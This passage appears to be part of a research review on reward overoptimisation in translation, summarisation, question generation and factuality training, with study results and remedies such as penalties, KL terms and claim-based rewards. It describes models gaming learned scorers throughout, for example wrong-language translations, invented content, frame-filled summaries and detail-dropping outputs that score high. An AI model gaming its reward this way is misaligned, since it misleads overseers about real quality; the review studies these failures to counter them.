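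In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality-estimation scores to train two translators, LLaMA-2-7B (a general language model) and NLLB-200-1.3B (a translation model that covers 200 languages). They first trained both to imitate human translations. In each later round, the translator generated eight translations of each of 1,024 source texts and was trained on the highest-scoring translation of each text. The scores came from two versions of COMET-QE, which predicts human ratings, and from UniTE-MUP, another quality-estimation model.

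Some bad translations scored far higher than good ones. These are the COMET-QE scores for three translations of a Chinese title into English:

| Translation | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| The same words, then five tips on sensible drinking | Invented content | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

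Such errors were rare at first but could surge late in training. With this version of COMET-QE, the score rose while quality fell in three of the four combinations of translator and language group. The worst case was NLLB on language pairs with little training data. He and colleagues measured quality mainly with BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a human one:

| Direction | Before reward training | After | After, with a penalty |
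|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average BLEURT | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| Average COMET | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

The outputs had severe wrong-language errors. In the run where BLEURT fell by 18 points, COMET rose by 2.4, even though it also uses a human translation. He et al. suspect that COMET and COMET-QE are similar enough to fail to detect the same errors.

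To fix this, they subtracted a penalty when the translation was too long or too short relative to the source, or when a language detector found the wrong language. They made the penalty infinite, so the procedure chose such a translation only when it had no acceptable alternative. BLEURT then rose steadily in all four combinations.

LLaMA did not collapse even without the penalty. On the same low-resource languages and with the same scorer, it improved from 58.6 to 69.6 without the penalty and to 69.5 with it. NLLB trained for twice as many rounds at ten times the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

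Professional translators also compared the penalised LLaMA system with its imitation-trained starting point. They judged its translations at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Training therefore rarely made a translation worse, but because these figures include ties, they don't show how often it helped. The translators did not compare versions with and without the penalty.

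He and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't address hallucinations. In the whisky example, five invented tips make the translation suspiciously long, but a single tip might fit within the permitted length, and it would be in the right language.

In 2026, Kanojia and colleagues still had to add a language detector to their reference-free scorers. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains a multilingual translator with GRPO on source texts alone, using a reward designed to counter the exploitation of quality estimation. The reward adds a check for the target language and a word-alignment score, which depends on matching words in the source with words in the translation. Alignment should help expose omissions and invented passages, but it seems less suited to detecting a translation that has all the right words in the wrong roles.

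### Summaries with three bad habits

The Summary Loop's reward combines coverage of an article's keywords with fluency. During training, Laban and colleagues noticed three ways in which the summariser exploited it, and they deducted 2 points for each:

- **Repetition.** This is the rule against repeated three-word sequences mentioned earlier.
- **Unfinished sentences.** The summariser often ran into the length limit in the middle of a sentence. The rule penalises any summary that lacks the marker for the end of the text.
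- **Frame-filling.** At one point every summary had the form "X talks with Y about the Z", with names and keywords from the article in the gaps. This earned a little coverage on almost any article, but the statements were often false. The rule looks at the last 100 summaries and applies when one word takes up the same position in more than half of them.

A 2-point deduction is severe, given that human summaries average only 2.57. But it doesn't always change what the summariser learns, because the self-critical loss depends on the difference between two summaries' scores. If both summaries have the same fault, both lose 2 points and the penalty cancels out. The penalty takes effect only when the summariser happens to produce one of the two without the fault.

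The rules mostly prevented the habits they targeted. In the finished systems, 2% of summaries broke the repetition rule, 5% broke the rule on endings and 2.5% broke the rule on frames. But 24% of the summaries that Laban checked by hand still contradicted the article. The frame rule detects repeated patterns of words, so it catches false statements only when they follow such a pattern. It would miss a false sentence with a new structure. It would also miss three stock frames used in rotation if no word filled the same position more than half the time.

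### Questions that nobody can answer

Programs that write questions about a passage are useful for tests and tutoring. A question-answering model seems a natural way to score the questions, since a good question should have an answer in the passage. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) gave a generator a passage and an answer, and rewarded it when the question-answering model recovered that answer from its question. They also tried rewarding questions that a language model found predictable.

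One passage describes John Wesley and Charles Wesley, two founders of the Methodist church, as Anglicans. The generator trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" This isn't a proper question, but it contains the word next to the answer in the passage, which helps the question-answering model find the answer. With the predictability reward alone, the generator kept repeating the phrase "according to the writings of the church's founders".

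Combining the two rewards improved both automatic scores, but human ratings fell from 3.34 to 3.05 out of 5 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Across all the questions that people rated, the question-answering score correlated with relevance at 0.44, and the language-model score correlated with fluency at 0.36. Both correlations are higher than the 0.29 that Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE, but they arise mostly because terrible questions received low scores. The scores hardly distinguished mediocre questions from good ones.

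Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested separate rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability. Their answerability reward depends only on how confident a question-answering model is in its answer, c, whether or not the answer is right:

reward = −log(1 − c)

A confidence of 0.9 earns 2.30. The baseline is 0.69, so the update makes a question more likely only if c is above 0.5. People then rated questions about 200 documents:

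| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the answerability reward raised that reward but made the questions less answerable. Many questions in the scorer's training data were about dates, so it gave high scores to any question containing "what year". Such questions grew from 11.2% of the generator's output to 45.0%. One high-scoring example was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?"

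The relevance reward improved all three ratings. Its scorer had learned to distinguish human-written questions from damaged ones, including questions with a name from another document or the wrong name from the same document. The generator often made these naming errors. The reward also agreed with human judgement better than the other two did. A reference-free reward can therefore produce real gains when its scorer detects the errors that matter for the task.

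### How well do the remedies work?

The false summary in which the chess champion beats the schoolgirl received a reward of 1.91, higher than the 1.85 for the true summary.

**Rule-based penalties** have the most direct evidence, from He and colleagues' translations and the Summary Loop, and they take little compute. But a developer has to notice a failure before writing a rule for it, and the rules depend on surface features such as length, language and repetition. They would miss the false chess summary, which is as long as the true one, in the right language and free of repetition. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little data.

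**A KL penalty** discourages any change from the starting model, including changes that lead to failures nobody has thought of. Suppose the starting model writes the false chess summary 10% of the time and the true one 90%. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.06, reward and penalty balance when the odds of the false summary have grown by a factor of exp(0.06/0.1) = 1.8, which raises its share to 17%. Without the penalty, continued training would push the share towards 100%. The penalty therefore limits the damage, but the model still writes the false summary more often than it did before training.

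The right β also depends on the scale of the reward. The German version of the whisky title scored 1.74 points higher than the correct translation. With β at 0.1, its odds could grow by a factor of exp(17.4), or about 36 million, compared with a factor of 5.7 with β at 1.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality to determine when to stop, and it doesn't help if quality falls from the start, as it did in He and colleagues' worst case. Average quality can also rise while false statements become more common, so a developer who stops at the peak may still have a less faithful generator.

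**Combining several scorers** can stop a generator from exploiting the flaws of any one of them. In Hosking and Riedel's study, training on the question-answering reward alone raised perplexity by 226, while training on both that and the language-model reward lowered it by 16. Human ratings still fell. In Xie and colleagues' study, the combined rewards raised the answerability score more than twice as much as the answerability reward alone did, but human-rated answerability fell from 0.67 to 0.53. A combination helps only if one of its scorers detects the error and has enough weight. For example, coverage and fluency together still favour the false chess summary.

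**Refreshing the scorer** means retraining it on the generator's new outputs so that it learns to judge them. This works best with new human judgements. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which repeated rounds of human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round brought a smaller gain. The refreshed scorer will still miss fluent false statements if the human raters do.

Hosking and Riedel tried a version without new ratings. They trained a scorer to tell generated questions from human ones and kept updating it while the generator trained. The generator got better at producing questions that the scorer classified as human. But when they combined this reward with the other two, people rated the questions 2.89 for fluency and 2.82 for relevance, both below the starting point. Laban and colleagues kept their scorers fixed because they feared that models trained together could learn to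 coordinate, raising the scores without improving the text.

A stronger scorer doesn't guarantee a solution either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust in training. However, Wang and colleagues describe more recent work on reward models that reason before they score. These models did better than simpler ones in validation, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a generator trained on them.

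**Testing on a measure that training didn't use** can reveal overoptimisation, though it doesn't prevent it. NLLB's collapse was visible in its BLEURT scores but not in its COMET scores. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the use of one metric for both optimisation and evaluation "metric interference", and cites evidence that it inflates scores and weakens their agreement with human judgement. Even a different metric may have the same weaknesses, because, as He and colleagues note, most good translation scorers learn from the same WMT ratings.

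The second measure can also fall without the output getting worse. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translation models on BLEURT, a reference-based reward. BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese to English. Yet in pairwise comparisons over three language pairs, people preferred the BLEURT-trained system's coverage of the content in 23% of cases and the original system's in 17%. They saw no difference in fluency, and the gain in accuracy of meaning was small and uneven.

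The false chess summary could pass this test as well. If the reference is the true sentence, the false summary contains exactly the same words, so ROUGE-1 gives it a perfect score. Human raters would catch the error if they checked who won.

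## Can faithfulness itself be made the reward?

An entailment model can check whether an article supports what a summary says. If the article reports that Lena Holt beat Viktor Petrov, the model should give a very low score to a summary in which Petrov beat Holt. Since 2023 several research groups have trained generators on such scores. Faithfulness usually rose, although most of the studies measured it only with other models. The summaries often lost detail, because shorter, vaguer text contains less that can be wrong.

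### Scoring each sentence against the source

As Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) explain in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, early entailment scorers that compared the whole article with the whole summary often did poorly. Later ones split the texts first. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
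2. Estimate the probability of support for every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the summary.

Here is an example with invented probabilities. The column headings are sentences from the source, and the rows are sentences from a summary:

| | "Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative primary." | "Goldsmith will run for mayor of London." | "Sadiq Khan is likely to be his main rival." | Highest |
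|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goldsmith hopes to become mayor of London." | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| "Sadiq Khan won the Conservative primary." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The summary's score is (0.92 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.48. As with average log-probability, the same error counts for less in a longer text. Adding three accurate sentences at 0.92 each would raise the score to 0.74. Scoring the summary by its weakest part instead gives 0.03 in both cases. DAE, one of the scorers that Chern and colleagues used as a reward, scores the grammatical links between words and uses the lowest of those scores.

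Splitting also causes errors. "The winner of the Conservative primary will probably face Sadiq Khan" is accurate, but it combines information from several source sentences, and no single one supports it. A scorer that compares single sentences may reject it, and a generator trained on that scorer would learn to stay close to one source sentence at a time.

### Perfect scores for useless summaries

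Entailment scores depend only on what the summary contains, so omissions don't lower them. Any sentence copied from the article scores close to 1, and so does "Lena Holt played chess", which leaves out the result that made the match news.

A generator can therefore raise its score by including fewer details, without becoming more accurate. If each detail independently has a 90% chance of being right, a summary with five details is entirely correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one with two details 81% of the time. Dropping three details is much easier to learn than getting them right. Relevance has to come from another part of the training, such as a penalty for moving away from a good summariser or a second reward for coverage.

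### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, relied on the penalty. They started with summarisers that had learned to imitate the introductory sentences of BBC articles, then trained them on

reward = (1 − α) × log p(article supports summary) + α × log [p₀(summary) / p(summary)]

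Here p₀ is the summary's probability under the starting model, and p is its probability under the current one. The second term is the KL penalty. The entailment model, which has 11 billion parameters, scores the whole article and summary in one pass. This single score can't show which words are unsupported, but the summaries are only one sentence long.

The constant α has a large effect because it determines an exponent. When reward and penalty balance, a summary's probability is proportional to

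p₀(summary) × p(article supports summary)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. If two summaries have support probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better-supported one by 1.5⁹, or about 38, with the lighter penalty, but only by 1.5⁴, or about 5, with the heavier one. If the starting model assigned the less-supported summary ten times the probability of the other, because journalists often write that way, only the lighter penalty would let training make the better-supported summary more likely.

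Roit and colleagues tried both values, along with different amounts of randomness in sampling. Three raters then answered four yes-or-no questions about each system's summaries of 100 articles. The table gives the percentage of positive answers:

| Summaries | Comprehensible | Faithful | Captures what matters | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Imitation of supported references only | 96.3 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
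| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, light penalty | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| BBC references | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

This is the strongest evidence from human raters that a faithfulness reward works. The share of faithful summaries doubled, and the raters saw no loss of clarity or relevance. For the system in the second row, Roit and colleagues instead used the same entailment model to discard unsupported references before imitation training. Faithfulness barely improved, which suggests that the scorer's information alone wasn't enough.

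The entailment model accepted 94.7% of the light-penalty summaries in the full test set, but most raters rejected 39 of the 100 they saw. In 28 of those 39, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. For example, one summary called a man the Irish ambassador when the article didn't mention his job. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it had learned similar facts in training.

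The light-penalty summaries were also shorter, averaging 17.7 words instead of 21.7. The share of their words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the average copied passage was still about one word long, so the summariser had not started copying sentences. One would expect a system that invents fewer names to use more of the article's vocabulary.

To find out what the reward changed, Roit and colleagues compared versions of the same summary from different stages of the heavier-penalty run. They picked 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summary had lost a detail. One originally reported that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death, and the later version left out the suspicion. In 13 cases, a broader phrase replaced a specific one. For example,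 a summary that had said astronauts "landed in Florida" later said they "returned to Earth".

The penalty didn't always prevent collapse. When Roit and colleagues repeated the training with a much smaller summariser (220 million parameters), its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. They suggest that a penalty based on a small starting model doesn't discourage uninformative summaries strongly enough.

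Chern and colleagues found a similar improvement with a different training method. Their generator writes several candidate summaries, and the loss penalises it whenever it considers a lower-scoring candidate more probable than a higher-scoring one, after an adjustment for length. They used 1,000 training articles from each of two datasets and kept the imitation loss, so the method also needs references. One expert compared the results with those of a ROUGE reward:

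| Reward | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance (1–5), CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, BBC | Relevance (1–5), BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 38% | 3.25 |
| BARTScore, source to summary | 99% | 3.96 | 51% | 3.50 |
| DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 50% | 3.29 |

The paper concludes that relevance didn't suffer, which fits the results on BBC articles better than those on CNN/DailyMail. The 99% may also be a result of copying. CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to be extractive, and a summariser that copied even more would be almost perfectly faithful. Chern and colleagues didn't measure copying, so their results can't rule this out.

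### Pairs that two scorers agree on

Ye and colleagues limit the loss of content by training the summariser on pairs of its own summaries that are nearly the same. Each pair is usually the two most probable summaries that a search procedure finds, or the most probable one and the greedy output. If both summaries cover the same points and differ in one name, training the summariser to prefer the more faithful one can't teach it to leave out half the article.

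Two scorers that need little compute then compare the versions with the source. SummaC-Conv splits the texts and scores entailment between the parts, while SBERTScore compares sentence embeddings. Ye and colleagues keep a pair only if both scorers rate the same version higher, and then train with DPO. This stage needs only source texts, although two of the four summarisers in the study had already been trained on reference summaries.

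Agreement makes the labels more reliable if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose each scorer judges 70% of pairs correctly, independently of the other. Both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%, and about 84% (49/58) of those shared judgments are correct. In the study, the scorers agreed on 63% to 73% of pairs. That could mean they were more accurate than in this example, or that they shared some mistakes.

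The main outcome was AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary:

| Model | BBC, before | BBC, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

BART, the oldest and smallest model, ended up about level with LLaMA. The two newer models gained much less, so BART's large improvement is a poor guide to what a developer could expect now.

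Each part of the method helped, though not in every run. With only SBERTScore to label the pairs, LLaMA's AlignScore on BBC articles fell from 86.1 to 85.0. With only SummaC-Conv, GPT-J's fell from 59.7 to 54.1 in one run. For BART on BBC articles, using both scorers gave 78.5, and discarding the pairs they disagreed on raised this to 86.6, but doing so on Reddit posts slightly lowered GPT-J's score. The similarity of the two summaries in each pair also mattered. BART's score reached only 72.0 when one summary came from random sampling and so differed a lot from the other.

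Nobody rated these summaries by hand. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv both test entailment against a split source, so they may give high scores to the same false statements. Ye and colleagues also report gains on FactCC, but Durmus and colleagues had found that FactCC's scores correlate more closely with copying than with human ratings of faithfulness. The main results don't include a measure of copying.

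Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare summaries of 500 texts from each dataset for overall quality, including factuality, informativeness and coherence. ChatGPT chose the summaries produced after training over those produced before it in only 39% to 51% of comparisons, and it often cited greater detail as a reason for its choices. Ye and colleagues call this detail excessive and say their summaries omit some of it to avoid errors.

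ChatGPT's verdict seems to contradict Roit and colleagues' raters, who thought the more faithful summaries were also better at capturing what matters, but none of the four questions those raters answered was about missing details. Without "on suspicion of manslaughter", the sentence about the arrests is more concise and still covers the main event. A reader who wants to know why the police made the arrests would prefer the longer version, if it were true.

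Training on general human preferences can make summaries less faithful. Ye and colleagues tested three models trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA. This fits the evidence that raters give too little weight to factual errors. But preference training doesn't always have this effect. Roit and colleagues' entailment model accepted 94.6% of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained system, about the same as the 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' own imitation-trained system. Training on the entailment reward raised their system's rate to 99.4%.

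### Checking claim by claim

A reward can include coverage directly if it counts claims in both directions. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes that a language model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. GPT-4o first lists the separate claims in the conversation. The model being trained writes three notes, and GPT-4o lists the claims in each. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains. The reward combines them:

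reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the conversation contains 20 claims. A note with a single correct claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, and scores 0.95. A note with 12 claims, 11 of them correct, has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.55, and scores 6.9. This removes the advantage of trivial notes, but a word-for-word transcript would score the full 10. The formula also gives a penicillin allergy the same weight as any other claim.

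The study used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Precision on held-out conversations rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. On a second dataset not used in training, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and recall from 0.65 to 0.70. Faithfulness and coverage can therefore improve together, at least by the measure that was also used as the reward. A variant that gave zero reward to notes scoring below 6 achieved nearly the same results with two passes through the training data instead of three.

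GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, compared notes written before and after training. It preferred the new notes for completeness and brevity, so the trained model evidently hadn't learned to copy the transcript. GPT-5 also counted fewer unsupported statements in the new notes. But when it chose the more factual note in each pair, its choices were almost evenly split, even though the paper's abstract describes a preference for the new ones. No clinician assessed the notes.

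Researchers have developed claim-level rewards further for long answers to general questions. These answers have no source text, so the scorer looks for evidence on the web or in a collection of documents, and the reward is for truth instead of faithfulness. Omission is still a problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. Adding a bonus for detail led to an answer full of accurate information that had little to do with the question. The paper therefore proposes a reward that also accounts for detail and relevance.

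Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formula for FactGRPO, a method with such a reward:

reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and a language model rates relevance. The constants a and b set the weights. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero but also favours long answers. An answer with three claims, all supported, gets 3/4 = 0.75 from this term. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 18/21 = 0.86, even though two of its claims are unsupported.

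Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual, including FactGRPO. None of the published results held up in full. When they trained the same Llama model with each method, none was significantly better than the model without the extra training, apart from two cases on long answers. FactGRPO's model included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of all the methods that gave long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points, so a count of supported claims can easily overstate an improvement. The test of FactGRPO used only a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't show that the full method fails.

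*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a stricter reward that, instead of counting, penalises an answer if the checker finds any error. Padding an answer with true claims then earns nothing, but an answer with one error scores no better than an answer with ten. The incentive to write less also returns because, as explained earlier, an answer with five details is more likely to contain an error than one with two.

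Claim-by-claim checking is also slow. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calculating the reward with FActScore, a standard claim checker, took 1,056 seconds per training step. The paper's own method took 127 seconds per step, after 20 hours spent preparing checklists. Faithfulness to a source should be faster to check than truth in general, because the evidence is already available. Jhaveri and colleagues also saved time by listing each conversation's claims only once.

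### Faithfulness and good writing together

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, address the loss of style. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to mark the unsupported passages in a text, using examples that people had annotated, and to judge which of two texts is better written. It then served as the scorer for other models. A response with no marked passages gets 1 point plus a reward for its writing. Otherwise it gets no writing reward, and its score is

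−(length of marked passages / length of response)

If 40 characters of a 400-character response are unsupported, the score is −0.1. The writing reward comes from a comparison with a reference answer, so only the faithfulness part is reference-free.

The table shows the results for another copy of the 4-billion-parameter model. The first two columns give the percentage of responses with an unsupported passage, and the last two are scores on a general benchmark:

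| Training | Summaries | Answers to questions | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The second and third rows show the trade-off. Rewarding only faithfulness nearly halved the creative-writing score and made the summaries shorter. Rewarding only writing made the summaries steadily longer and more than tripled the share that were unfaithful. HARPO kept most of the gain in faithfulness but lost much of the possible gain in writing.

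It isn't clear that withholding the writing reward caused the improvement. The average of the two rewards already ranks every clean response above every marked one. With writing scored from 0 to 1, a clean response gets at least (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and a marked one gets less than 0.5. The two rules differ among marked responses, where the average still rewards style. HARPO also changes the training data over time, from mostly creative writing to mostly tasks that require faithfulness. When Yu and colleagues mixed the tasks at random instead, 4.09% of summaries were unfaithful, no better than with the average. The order of the data may therefore matter more than the rule.

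The faithfulness figures come from the same scorer that supplied the reward. On summaries that people had labelled, it detected only 61% of the unfaithful ones. An error it misses gets the full writing reward during training and isn't counted in the results afterwards, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.08%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They ran each experiment once and didn't confirm the reduction with human raters or a separate checker.

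### Reasoning that the source doesn't support

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a correct answer can follow from false reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect this is why their DeepSeek model improved so little, since their scorers rated only the finished summary. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked both the answers and the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model that answered questions about news articles. They found that 67% of the answers were faithful to the article, but every sentence of the reasoning was also faithful in only 6% of cases.

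FaithRL scores the reasoning sentence by sentence. If the final answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each sentence that the source supports gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. The method also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unsupported sentence, has the model continue from there, and compares the old and new endings to see which led to a better result. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, judges support without a reference, but checking the final answer requires knowing the correct answer.

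Here too, the model learned a trivial optimum, writing sentences that were true but added nothing, since each scored a point. Nie and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for any supported sentence that closely resembles an earlier one. The first near-repeat scores 0.8 instead of 1, the next 0.6, and so on down to zero. They also penalised repeated phrases.

These are the averages over five sets of questions. "Ordinary GRPO" rewards only correct answers:

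| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | Faithful answers | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Faithful answers | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Faithful answers | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The reasoning improved more than the answers. On the news questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. With ordinary GRPO, the reasoning became less faithful during training even though the answers became more faithful.

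Restarting the reasoning seems to account for most of the gain in faithfulness. Without it, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, hardly more than the 66.2% before training, though the sentence scores and penalties alone raised accuracy to 54.3%. For the larger Qwen model, FaithRL took no more computing time than ordinary GRPO because the reasoning became much shorter.

FaithRL has somewhat better outside confirmation than HARPO, since a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results. People checked only the scorer, HHEM-2.1. Students marked the unsupported sentences in 200 of the DeepSeek model's responses, and the scorer agreed with them fairly well (86% precision, 83% recall). However, those responses came from the model before training, so they don't show whether the scorer remained as accurate after a generator was trained to score well on it.
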